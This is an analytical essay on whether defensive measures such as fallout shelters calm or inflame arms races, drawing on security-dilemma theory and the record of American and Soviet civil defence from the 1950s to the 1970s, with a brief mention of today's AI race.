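# Whether defensive investments stabilise or destabilise competitive races

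## Why a defensive measure can alarm a rival

In a competitive race, two or more states or companies spend to get ahead of one another or to avoid falling behind. Much of the money goes on the means of winning, such as warships, missiles or faster research, and some goes on protection, meaning anything that would reduce the harm from a rival's attack or an accident. Strategists have argued since the late 1950s about how protective spending affects a race, and most of their vocabulary comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

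A fallout shelter protects people from the radioactive dust of a nuclear explosion. It cannot attack anyone, yet strategists argued that a government that sheltered its people could bring war closer. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) classed city defences as predominantly offensive, alongside highly accurate warheads. This included both passive defence, which reduces the harm of an attack that arrives, and active defence, which stops the attack on its way. Each superpower held back from war partly because its own people were exposed, so a government that protected its people would have less reason to hold back. Whether defence brings conflict closer is now a question about AI too, as states and companies racing to build more capable systems also pay for incident response, shutdown plans and protected data centres.

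### The security dilemma

Herz (1950) named the underlying problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. In his account, groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to be safe. Even if no group wants a fight, this makes the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which renews the first group's worry.

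Jervis argued that many of the things a state does for its own security reduce the security of others. This is rarely true inside a country, where a householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours. But what states use to protect themselves can usually also be used to attack. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough for that could also raid coasts and cut other countries off from their colonies. German leaders before 1914 knew that the British fleet could block their trade, but the British often overlooked this.

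The security dilemma gets worse because a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rivals know it too, and then takes their objections as proof of bad intent. When the Senate held hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a state planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, any Soviet complaint would show that the Soviets were planning aggression. A government building shelters can easily reason the same way about a rival's complaints.

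### Two kinds of stability

Strategists distinguish two kinds of stability. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more in response to what the other has built. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems near.

Arms-race stability depends heavily on cost. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, a comparison now known as the cost-exchange ratio. If the state can offset a dollar with fifty cents, and the rival can offset those fifty cents with twenty-five, the additions keep shrinking and the two sides together spend less than two extra dollars. If offsetting a dollar takes a dollar fifty, each round of spending is larger than the last, and the race continues until the states exhaust their resources or agree to stop.

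Crisis stability depends on whether attacking is better than waiting, given the forces already in place. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could raise the chance of war merely by fearing each other's fear. He later illustrated this with a gunfight in the Old West, where each man has reason to shoot because the other may be about to shoot in self-defence (Schelling, 1980, a reissue of *The Strategy of Conflict*). If both were sure to live long enough to fire back with steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing first.

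A single measure can improve one kind of stability and damage the other. Schelling gave the example of a limit on missile numbers. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive a first strike for its threat of punishment to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker must fire just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, because each halving of the survivors takes another missile for every original target. In general, a force of *n* missiles requires the attacker to fire roughly *n* × log₂(*n*/100).

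A treaty limiting each side to 200 missiles would stop the buildup while both complied, but either side could then cut the other to the bare minimum with one salvo. If each side had 800 missiles, the race would have gone further and cost more, but an attacker that fired everything would still face about 400 in reply. Schelling warned that this duel was too simple to support a general argument for arms races. He also pointed out that low limits reward cheating, because a lead of two or three to one might give dominance when forces are small, while larger forces might require ten to one.

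Protective measures can also have opposing effects. Concrete over a missile silo discourages a first strike, but it gives a rival determined to threaten that silo a reason to build more missiles, or more accurate ones.

### Jervis's four situations

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether rivals can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. These two factors combine to give four situations.

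| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defence from attack | Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Nearest example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and states can often find compatible policies. Example: most periods of history |
| Rivals can tell defence from attack | Peaceful states can arm without menacing others, but aggression may still pay. Hypothetical example: both sides rely on missile submarines that an enemy can hunt down | States can be safe together, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find |

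A defence calms a rival only if the rival believes that it works. European leaders before 1914 had watched Bismarck win quick, easy wars and expected more of the same. They formed alliances in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and, once war seemed likely, felt strong pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then showed that defence had the advantage all along. Germany and France could both have secured themselves behind strong defences if they had understood this. Jervis therefore placed the Europe of that time in the most dangerous of his situations when judged by its beliefs, but in the safest when judged by its technology.

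For most of history, states combined fortifications with armies and mobile guns, which can hold ground or take it. Defensive and offensive functions are easier to tell apart in the nuclear examples. Submarine-launched missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not find other submarines. A state that wanted to threaten its rival's missile submarines needed detection equipment and hunting forces. Buying these would point to that aim but not prove it, since navies also need such forces to protect merchant shipping.

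Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars were already disputing whether anyone could distinguish offensive from defensive arms. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still see that some cases fell clearly on one side, even without a precise dividing line. Jervis sided broadly with Simon. He defined a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out of one's territory but cannot enter the enemy's, and he considered immobility its clearest mark. A shelter is as immobile as any fort, but its classification changed with the arrival of weapons against which no army could hold a frontier.

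### Assured retaliation and the two things one can protect

Neither superpower could expect to stop a large nuclear attack, but each could deter one through assured retaliation, the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. Deterrence therefore depends on the weapons that would survive that strike. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of survival. He compared mutual deterrence to the old custom of exchanging hostages, because each government holds the other's population at risk and so neither dares to attack.

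Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, observed that weapons that can kill civilians but cannot attack an enemy's missiles could be more stabilising, since they give nobody a reason to strike first. An accurate missile that spares cities and destroys silos is more provocative.

Protecting weapons and protecting people have opposite effects on stability. Buried missiles and hidden submarines ensure that a country can retaliate if attacked, but they do not protect its cities if it starts a war. City defences weaken the retaliation that a rival relies on for deterrence. Even defences too weak to stop a full attack might cope with the reduced and disorganised retaliation of a country that has already been hit. Jervis reports that some arms controllers therefore opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields. Some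 American analysts around 1960 even argued that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a country whose weapons can survive an attack has less need to use them quickly.

Protecting weapons is also easier. Schelling wrote that a defence giving Chicago an even chance of surviving one large bomb is a discouraging prospect, whereas a defence that saves a good part of the retaliatory force may be more than enough. He noted that the merits of civil defence depended on contingencies other than an all-out surprise attack, including limited war and mischief by a third country, so he did not conclude that it was always a mistake. In those cases, shelters might save many lives without much effect on the balance between the main rivals.

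How much a government should worry about a rival's defensive measures depends on how easily a surprise attack could destroy its ability to retaliate. Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Western writers had vastly underestimated how hard it would be to strike back after such an attack. If he was right, even a modest programme to protect cities could make a nervous rival doubt its deterrent. Others thought that a handful of surviving bombs would deter anyone. If so, shelters would make little difference, and a rival that spent money responding to them would be wasting it.

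The historian Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, doubts the framework more fundamentally. He argues that strategists never settled on a definition of strategic stability and took their picture of how wars begin from simplified accounts of 1914 and Pearl Harbor. Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, but it followed American demands on Japan that all sides understood to make war very likely. Britain and France ran the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century without fighting each other. Gavin also cites an official American history of the nuclear competition, written from classified documents, which largely ruled out arms racing as the explanation for what either superpower deployed. His objection is serious because it means that anyone who claims a defence provoked a rival needs evidence that the rival decided differently because of it, as well as a plausible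 mechanism.

### Four effects of defence on a race

Defence most obviously calms a rivalry by lowering what an attacker can gain. Strategists call this deterrence by denial when it discourages an attack by making success unlikely. Defence also gives the defender time. Jervis argued that a state that can survive a surprise or a broken agreement need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent from behind the Channel, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt bound to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was similarly about the country's margin of safety. Opponents thought it was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, so they saw less need to hurry.

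Defence can also free its owner to threaten or attack. Nazi Germany fortified its western border, and according to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once they saw that France could not enter Germany. In 1973, Egypt could not have attacked Israel without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield, even though such missiles seem defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range.

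A state that relies on nuclear threats has a further motive for wanting such freedom. Gavin points out that the United States accepted mutual vulnerability while also trying to defend West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, with nuclear threats that were hard to believe because the United States was itself vulnerable. In July 1961 Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that the purpose of any nuclear use there would be to raise the level of risk for the Soviet Union. In such a contest, a leader with a sheltered population might be willing to accept more risk.

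In Jervis's account, the most favourable position is one in which a state would lose little if others cheated it but a great deal if relations collapsed altogether. Defences that reduce the loss from being cheated are therefore calming, because they help everyone to cooperate. Defences become threatening when they make a general collapse tolerable, since other states then have no leverage over the defended state. Much city defence against all-out war has this threatening effect.

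Risk compensation is a separate problem that requires no hostile plan. People sometimes take more risk because a protective measure has reduced the danger, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. Similarly, a government that expects to recover quickly from an accident may test less thoroughly or keep its forces closer to hair-trigger alert, which exposes its neighbours to more danger without giving them any of the protection. The theory of the security dilemma cannot settle whether people behave this way, or whether they do so enough to cancel the benefit, because these are empirical questions.

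Finally, a defence tells rivals something about its owner's intentions. What it tells them is the most disputed part of the subject.

### When a defence signals restraint

The security dilemma exists partly because states cannot be sure of one another's intentions. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, restates the tragic result that states with compatible basic goals can still end up in competition and at war. Glaser is a defensive realist, one of those who think that states mainly want security and can sometimes show it. When defensive forces work well and look different from offensive ones, a state can buy only defensive forces, which shows restraint without making the state unsafe.

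The choice can persuade a rival only if it is a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built models of reassurance between distrustful states on this principle. The sacrifice must be small enough that a state seeking only safety would accept it in return for being trusted, and too large for a state that means to expand. Spending money is not enough, because an aggressor may buy the same defences. As Jervis put it, "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests." If nine in ten peaceful states and nine in ten aggressors would build a line of forts, a rival that sees the forts learns nothing about which kind of state built them.

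A state can reassure a rival by giving up a defence that could also support an attack. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Strong bases in the Philippines would have protected American territory, but they would also have supported a campaign against Japan. The United States refused any limit on its defences in Hawaii, which was much farther from Japan, on the ground that they posed no threat to Japan.

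A state that builds shelters while cutting the weapons it would need for a first strike gives up a capability that an aggressor would want to keep. If it builds accurate missiles along with the shelters, it gives up no such capability, so its rival has good reason to consider the two together.

Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, reply that states cannot rely much on any signal of this kind. States can never be sure what others intend, and one that guesses wrong may not survive, so it is prudent to seek as much power as possible. Jervis partly agrees. A peaceful government cannot bind its successors, and leaders often misjudge what an arms programme means because they underestimate how threatening their own side looks. At the London naval conference of 1930, a Japanese spokesman took America's refusal to concede ten percentage points in the cruiser ratio as a sign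 that it wanted to remain able to attack. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain, rightly suspicious of Germany, used similar reasoning, asking what it could want with more forces when it was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully.

Rivals can benefit from the distinction between defence and attack even when they are unsure of a state's intentions. Offensive forces usually take time to build and are hard to hide, so a state that has relied on defences must build up those forces before it can use its defences to support an attack, and rivals can prepare in the meantime. They get less warning if the state already has offensive forces, and none if it adds shelters to a large missile force, whatever its intentions.

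## American fallout shelters, 1957–1964

### The Gaither plan

The United States already had a large force of nuclear bombers when its leaders debated whether to shelter the whole population. Congress refused to pay for public shelters in the early 1950s, and the hydrogen bomb then persuaded the Eisenhower administration that no affordable shelter could save a city. Officials planned instead to evacuate the cities before Soviet bombers arrived. But in 1954 an American test in the Pacific spread fallout a hundred miles downwind, so people who fled the cities would need shelter too. In 1956 Val Peterson, the head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, asked President Eisenhower for $32.4 billion for public shelters, according to *Rock to Hide Me*, Atomic Skies' history of one shelter scheme. Eisenhower responded by appointing a committee under H. Rowan Gaither.

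More than ninety people contributed to the committee's work, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the National Security Council received the report on 7 November 1957. The committee recommended fallout shelters across the country. These shelters surround their occupants with enough concrete or earth to stop gamma rays until the radiation outside fades, which officials expected to take about two weeks, but they do little against blast or fire. Blast shelters for the cities would have to wait for more research.

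The fallout shelters would cost $22.5 billion, or about $125 for each American, at a time when the country spent about $40 billion a year on its military. Budget officials calculated that the government could pay for the committee's most urgent measures over five years and still run a surplus, but that adding the shelters would create a $19 billion deficit.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records the Council's discussion of shelters on 16 January 1958 and shows how early the main arguments took shape. Leo Hoegh, Peterson's successor, argued that shelters would convince the enemy that the United States could survive an attack and was therefore ready to retaliate. He said they would also strengthen American diplomats in negotiations and might save 50 million lives. He called them sound insurance, at about the price of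 a year's cover for a car.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that the country would be better off with shelters if it could have them by a wave of the hand, but he objected to a big building programme. He thought that a nation could not easily keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at once, and that the programme would tell Americans their government had lost faith in its power to deter war. He also thought that allies who could not afford the same protection would see a "Fortress America". Late in the meeting he remarked that the two superpowers should perhaps agree not to build shelters.

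Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was alone in suggesting that shelters might provoke an attack. He said that if completed shelters would deter the Soviet Union, a big programme might lead it to strike before they were finished. Eisenhower's doubts were more basic. He did not believe the country could function after losses on the scale under discussion, and people in Europe had told him that a large American shelter programme would push their countries into neutrality.

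The Council decided against a nationwide programme and gave priority to retaliatory forces and active defences. It recorded that cost had been a consideration but not the deciding one. It also required that any later shelter measures avoid making the United States look like "a nation preoccupied with preparations for war". Concern about appearances therefore shaped the policy, though the members were thinking mainly of allies and the American public. The remaining effort was tiny. The State Department's *Briefing note for the 372d NSC meeting* puts the expected cost of five measures that Eisenhower approved in March 1958 at $28.5 million for the coming fiscal year. By late June, civil defence officials and the Budget Bureau had settled on about $11 million.

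### Kahn's case for a believable threat

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the Air Force, wanted shelters for a more ambitious purpose. His reasoning in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) began with the American promise to defend Western Europe.

The Soviet army was larger than any force the United States was willing to keep in Europe, so Washington relied on the threat of nuclear war. Kahn doubted that anyone would believe this threat once the Soviet Union could strike back. The threat to retaliate for an attack on the United States itself was believable, and he called this Type I deterrence. The threat to destroy the Soviet Union over Berlin was much less believable, because a president would be sacrificing American cities to defend a foreign one.

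Kahn's answer was Type II deterrence, a credible threat to strike first in response to an extreme provocation. American forces would destroy as many Soviet nuclear weapons as they could on the ground, and the Soviet Union would fire whatever it had left, in some disorder. As Atomic Skies explains the argument, without shelters even this weakened reply would kill millions of Americans, so no president would order the first strike, and Soviet leaders would know it. If most Americans were in shelters, a president might give the order. Soviet leaders would have to take that possibility seriously and would leave Berlin alone.

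The argument requires only that shelters bring expected deaths below the number a president would accept for the sake of an ally, and that Soviet leaders believe the shelters have done so. Kahn imagined a president asking how he could go to war when almost every American city would be destroyed, and wrote that the answer ought to be "That's not entirely fatal, we've built some spares."

Critics accepted most of this but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Civil defense*, a pamphlet distributed by the American Friends Service Committee, Waskow (1961) agreed that shelters belonged with a strategy of attacking the enemy's weapons. But he warned that this strategy rewards whoever fires first, so in a severe crisis it would set off the reciprocal fear that Schelling had described.

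Waskow also described how an American first strike might unfold. Washington would want to evacuate the cities before it issued an ultimatum, and some planners envisaged starting more than a day ahead. The Soviet government would see the evacuation and have that time to decide whether to strike first. Waskow concluded that "one major defect of civil defense is that it leads to war". He preferred a standoff in which both sides had retaliatory forces that could survive an attack and neither side protected its people.

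Kahn and Waskow agreed that shelters would make an American first strike more credible, but they disagreed about what frightened Soviet leaders would do. The threat of a first strike would keep the peace if those leaders mainly wanted gains they could give up when the risk rose, but would give them a reason to attack first if they mainly feared attack. Neither man could find out which motive was stronger by studying shelters.

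Waskow attributed the belief in controlled nuclear war mostly to Air Force officers and tied it closely to civil defence. But according to Atomic Skies, the Air Force objected to civil defence and would not pay for Kahn's study of it at RAND, so the Ford Foundation paid for it.

Kahn himself soon claimed less. Brown, Gastil and colleagues (1965), including Kahn, reviewed the question for the Office of Civil Defense in *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense*. They thought that even fairly large programmes would probably add little to the credibility of American promises to allies, because some attacks would still kill tens of millions of people. But they still saw an advantage in bargaining, arguing that an American negotiator could press harder if a war would kill 90 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of the American. They admitted that shelters might make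 leaders slightly less unwilling to use nuclear weapons in a very intense crisis, but thought that a better chance of deterring the crisis itself would more than make up for this. That argument again assumes that Soviet leaders would back down.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin counted as arms control any cooperation between potential enemies that would make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. Shelters might make a war less deadly while making it more likely or more expensive to prepare for. By that standard, whether to approve of shelters depends on which wars are likely and what else the government is building, so Schelling did not fit either camp.

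Brown and colleagues proposed ways to get the benefit of shelters without the danger. One was a treaty under which both sides would cut their nuclear weapons substantially while building up their defences. Smaller arsenals would make the defences effective, and effective defences would reduce the gain from cheating by hiding a few missiles. They also suggested that the superpowers cooperate on civil defence, so that each would find it easier to see the other's shelters as a humane precaution. Such a treaty is a better answer to Waskow's objection than any argument about Soviet psychology, because it removes the missiles that make shelters useful for a first strike.

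### Kennedy's insurance policy

President Kennedy gave a different reason for building shelters. In his May 1961 *Special Message To Congress*, Kennedy (1961) said that civil defence "cannot deter a nuclear attack". If American retaliatory forces were strong enough, he said, the country did not need shelters for deterrence, and if those forces were too weak, shelters would be no substitute. But deterrence assumes rational leaders, and a war might start through miscalculation, accident or an irrational decision, so he proposed shelters as insurance for civilians.

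The Department of Defense under Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued in the same terms. Its *DOD Fallout Shelter Prog NOV 1963* (1963) estimated that a nationwide system would save tens of millions of lives, about half of them in cities of more than 50,000 people. In the attack it charted, 41 per cent of the population lived where the bombs would cause no physical damage. Fallout would be the main danger to these people, and a basement with thick walls could save their lives.

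The insurance view is a persuasive account of why a government might want shelters, but it does less to reassure a rival, because a later president could use the same shelters for Kahn's purpose. Kennedy also blurred his own distinction by presenting the insurance to Americans in a speech about their readiness to fight. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in Berlin. Kennedy answered on television on 25 July 1961. *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (Kennedy, 1961) asked for $207 million for civil defence along with about $3.2 billion more for the armed forces.

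Steuart Pittman, the assistant secretary of defense for civil defence, went further, saying that building shelters gave Americans an opportunity "to demonstrate their will to face up to thermonuclear war". This presents shelters as a show of resolve, which is much closer to Kahn's argument than to the case for shelters as insurance.

According to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980), Kennedy's request included $93 million for fallout shelters, and the speech set off a rush of interest in them. Only about 1,500 homes in the country had shelters when he took office. After the speech, officials handed out 22 million copies of a booklet on family shelters, and the federal housing agency offered insured loans for building them. The number of shelter manufacturers rose from forty in July to at least 120 in September.

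For each homeowner who decided to build a shelter, at least a hundred did not. Some homeowners faced high water tables or dishonest contractors, and one civil defence official found that 27 of the 30 home shelters he inspected did not meet minimum requirements. Many Americans also disliked what a private shelter implied. A hardware dealer in Texas told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to keep the neighbours out. When a Jesuit priest defended the right to keep neighbours out, the Episcopal bishop of Washington called it "utterly immoral".

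The government's own effort concentrated on public space. According to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy's Civil Defense Goals Announced*, officials set out to find room for a quarter of the population in existing buildings, mostly in basements and interior corridors, and to stock it with five days of food and two weeks of water. In early 1962 Time magazine reported that Kennedy had asked for $700 million for the next fiscal year, as a step towards his longer-term goal of shelter for 180 million people. Most of it, $460 million, would subsidise schools, hospitals and similar institutions that built shelters.

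Congress was not interested, and by July 1962 Kennedy was complaining publicly about the apathy. *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters* (Realtime1960s) quotes him as saying, "When the skies are clear, no one is interested." Two years later, *Alternative Civil Defense Programs and Postures* (Brown, 1964) described the existing programme, at about $200 million a year, as roughly the minimum worth having. Officials were still trying to get a full fallout programme started in Congress. At that rate, the government would have needed more than a century to spend what the Gaither committee had requested.

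### Did the shelters provoke Moscow?

Strauss feared that the Soviet Union would attack before the shelters were ready. To do so, Soviet leaders would have had to prefer an immediate war, against American forces fully able to retaliate, to a future in which the United States was harder to hurt. A more plausible danger is that shelters would tip an already severe crisis into war.

Brown and colleagues answered this too. They wrote that Soviet leaders were unlikely to believe a president would trust shelters to keep American losses acceptable, and that starting a nuclear war would be almost the worst choice open to Moscow as long as American forces were superior and hard to destroy. This is a good reply, but it deals mainly with the safety of American weapons. The temptation to fire first also depends on whether Soviet leaders expected to lose their own weapons by waiting, and Brown and colleagues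 noted signs that the Soviet Union had done little to harden its strategic forces. Having exposed missiles would have given Soviet leaders more reason to worry about American shelters.

Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, told an interviewer in Moscow in early 1962 that shelters were "nothing but coffins and tombs prepared in advance", as Time reported. If he meant it, American shelters gave him no reason to build more missiles, let alone to attack. But he was speaking in public while Congress was considering Kennedy's request, and he had reason to discourage the Americans whether or not he thought shelters worked. His remark therefore does not show what Soviet planners assumed.

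The order of events does little to support the critics' charge that the shelter programme provoked the Soviet Union. Kennedy listed Khrushchev's increase in the Soviet military budget among his reasons for the measures he announced in July 1961, so the increase cannot have been a response to them. Khrushchev announced at the end of August that he would resume nuclear tests, but by then East Germany had sealed off East Berlin and Kennedy had asked for a large military buildup. Either matters far more to a military planner than a survey of basements for shelter space. Without direct evidence that a Soviet decision depended on the shelters, it is hard to believe that such a small programme was a provocation. The American experience also cannot show how Moscow would have reacted to a programme costing $22.5 billion.

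The American reaction to Soviet shelters offers a rough comparison. According to the State Department memorandum of the January 1958 meeting, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, guessed that one in six Soviet city dwellers had access to a shelter. Hoegh wanted to build American shelters in response. Nobody proposed adding bombers or missiles, and Dulles said that the Soviet programme need not determine what the United States did. The comparison proves little, because his figure was uncertain and the shelters were mostly of a wartime type, but it does show that a nervous government learned of a rival's shelters and did not treat them as preparation for an attack.

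### Did they make war more thinkable?

Dulles and Hoegh disagreed about whether shelters would embolden American leaders. Hoegh expected firmer diplomacy, whereas Dulles thought city dwellers who still lacked protection from blast might demand peace on any terms. Waskow later agreed with Hoegh that shelters would embolden leaders, but he considered this dangerous. He feared that a belief that shelters worked, even if false, would push a future administration to the brink of war when it should be negotiating.

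The programme was too small to test for risk compensation, which requires people to feel safer. In the early 1960s, neither the president nor the public had much reason to feel that way. Brown, who favoured more civil defence, wrote that protection at the minimum level certainly would not help leaders stand firm at the peak of a crisis, since they would know how vulnerable the country was.

The record shows little sign that shelters made Americans comfortable with nuclear war, as critics had predicted they would. Officials and magazines spent the second half of 1961 telling Americans that they could survive a nuclear war, and this often made them think harder about it and dislike what they found. Robey (2017), in *The Atomic American*, argues that Americans used what they had learned about nuclear science to push back against the Cold War state, and came to see nuclear weapons as an obstacle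 to peace and health. Her argument covers the whole period from 1945 to 1963, so shelters can explain only part of this change.

### Could the Soviet Union have cancelled them cheaply?

By Hoegh's figures, $22.5 billion would have saved perhaps 50 million people, or one life for every $450. Critics replied that these gains would disappear as soon as the enemy adjusted. Barry Commoner, a plant physiologist, told *Time*, "The enemy can negate all our defense, as we can his." Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered a shelter programme prudent but feared that home shelters would be obsolete before the country had finished building them, partly because bombs were getting bigger. A 50-megaton explosion could set fire to wooden houses up to sixty miles away while people sheltered in their basements.

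Brown tested the point with a RAND war game, calculating deaths in thirteen attacks that ranged from a few hundred megatons to more than 14,000. He found that good fallout shelters for everyone, at $1 billion a year for five years, would work very well if the enemy avoided cities but very poorly if many weapons hit them. In that case, about half the population might die unless emergency measures in the days before the attack succeeded. For $5 billion a year the country could add blast shelters in urban areas. An attack on the cities with 300 ten-megaton bombs would then kill no more than 30 million people by blast, still about a third of the urban population.

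The critics were therefore right that a determined enemy could defeat fallout shelters by changing its targets, but this weakens their other charge. The Soviet Union only needed to be able to destroy American cities to deter an American attack, and fallout shelters barely reduced that ability. Urban blast shelters on the scale of Brown's larger programmes would have reduced it more, giving Soviet planners a reason to build more or bigger weapons.

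Brown and colleagues hoped to avoid most of the cost by drawing up detailed plans and building only if relations with Moscow collapsed. They thought the country might be able to spend $20 billion usefully on shelters within a year. Their precedent was 1950, when Congress was debating a defence budget of about $15 billion, then authorised $60 billion after North Korea invaded the South. Such plans are cheap and give a rival little to react to in quiet years. But they delay construction until a time of extreme tension, when a rival would have the most reason to mistake it for preparation to strike first.

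## Civil defence from the Soviet programme of the 1970s to Europe's shelters today

American spending on shelters fell through the later 1960s, while the Soviet Union kept building. By the mid-1970s officials in Washington had to interpret the Soviet shelters, a problem Waskow and other critics had expected American shelters to pose for Moscow.

### What the CIA found

Soviet civil defence was a nationwide programme under military control, led by a deputy defence minister and with more than 100,000 full-time staff, according to the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978). The total would exceed 16 million if it included all the civilian units that official guidelines called for, though many of these people took part only nominally. Work had sped up in the late 1960s, but the CIA did not consider it a crash effort.

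The Soviet programme gave priority to leaders, then essential workers, then everyone else. It probably had enough blast shelters for about 110,000 officials, managers and civil defence staff. Shelters at key industrial plants could hold 12 to 24 per cent of the workforce. Across the country, more than 15,000 shelters had room for 10 to 20 million people, or roughly 10 to 20 per cent of those living in cities of more than 100,000.

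The top of each range is double the bottom because the analysts did not know whether each person would get a square metre of floor or half of one. The ranges do not reflect other uncertainties. The CIA was confident that more analysis would raise the city figure but could not tell by how much. It also excluded underground railways, which in Moscow alone might hold 17 to 34 per cent of the population, because the authorities might need the tunnels for evacuation and the stations might lack air and water supplies. A later official estimate suggested less protection. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as putting the share of sheltered workers at only 6 to 12 per cent.

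The programme's cost was even harder to interpret. The CIA could not estimate the total, but it priced staff, military civil defence units and shelter construction at about 400 million roubles in 1976, less than 1 per cent of estimated Soviet defence spending. Duplicating these in the United States would have cost about $2 billion, some fourteen times the federal civil defence budget. Much of that sum reflects American wages, because manpower made up 70 per cent of the dollar cost but only 40 per cent of the rouble cost. A US congressional hearing record from the mid-1970s includes a figure of over $1 billion a year for Soviet spending, and by 1984 the Heritage Foundation was putting the programme's cost at $2–3 billion. Readers of such figures could easily think the Soviet commitment was much larger than it was.

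Soviet planners intended to evacuate most city dwellers in a period of high tension. The government would give the order through the mass media, and people would go by bus, train or on foot to places already assigned to them in the countryside. The CIA thought most of the urban population could get out in two or three days, though the largest cities might need a week. It found no evidence that any large city had practised the evacuation by moving its people.

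To estimate the effect of the preparations, the agency simulated an American attack in retaliation for a Soviet first strike. With a few hours' notice, Soviet casualties would be well over 100 million, more than half of them deaths. Two or three days to prepare would cut the total by more than half, mostly through evacuation. With a week or more, casualties might fall to the low tens of millions, about half of them deaths. But the simulation assumed that the United States would aim at military and economic targets rather than at people, and that its forces would stay on ordinary daily alert while the Soviet Union evacuated its cities.

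Soviet industry could not be protected from nuclear attack, however much warning it had. Official doctrine called for dispersing factories, but managers often built new plants beside old ones and filled the open ground at fuel depots with more storage tanks. The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders almost certainly believed civil defence improved their chances of surviving a war, but that they could not be confident in it. It did not think the programme would embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

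### Two readings of the same shelters

Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had taken a darker view in his annual report for 1976, writing that an "asymmetry" in civil defence now affected the credibility of the American deterrent. That April, at the hearing published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), Senator William Proxmire said this sounded to him like "a four-bit word for 'gap'", and recalled other gaps that had turned out not to exist. He asked why a Soviet effort dating from the Second World War suddenly seemed important, and whether it showed a willingness to fight a nuclear war or a fear that American strength made one unavoidable.

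He suspected that American plans had changed more than Soviet ones. In January 1974 James Schlesinger, Rumsfeld's predecessor, had announced that the United States would develop far more accurate missiles, which could attack Soviet forces in a limited nuclear war. Anyone planning such a war had to consider which country's population would survive it better.

Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who had helped to negotiate the first arms agreements with Moscow, was alarmed by the Soviet programme. In his scenario, the Soviet Union attacks American nuclear forces first. The American president then decides not to retaliate, because a further Soviet strike would fall on unprotected Americans, while the Soviet Union has protected many of its own people. Nitze thought an American civil defence programme would be the cheapest way to remove this instability, but he did not think the public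 would support one.

He also believed that civil defence worked. As a director of the American survey of wartime bombing, he had studied Hiroshima, where most of the few people who used the crude shelters survived, even directly under the explosion. He pointed out that the most numerous American warhead of 1976 had less than twice the destructive power of the bombs dropped on Japan. The comparison is accurate for one warhead, but each superpower had thousands by then, so Hiroshima is a poor guide to rescue, medical care and food supply after a full attack.

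Physicists debated the same question in *Civil defense in limited war* (1976), where Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner argued that the new weapons justified another look at shelters and Sidney Drell argued that they did not. Wigner had already called assured destruction a myth in the title of a 1970 article. On this view, a Soviet evacuation would greatly weaken American retaliation.

Wolfgang Panofsky and Richard Garwin, who testified beside Nitze, were sceptics, like Drell. Panofsky had argued in 1973 that the vulnerability of both populations was a physical consequence of the weapons, which neither government could change by adopting a different policy. On this view, shelters might save some people in some wars, but they could not remove the threat to either side.

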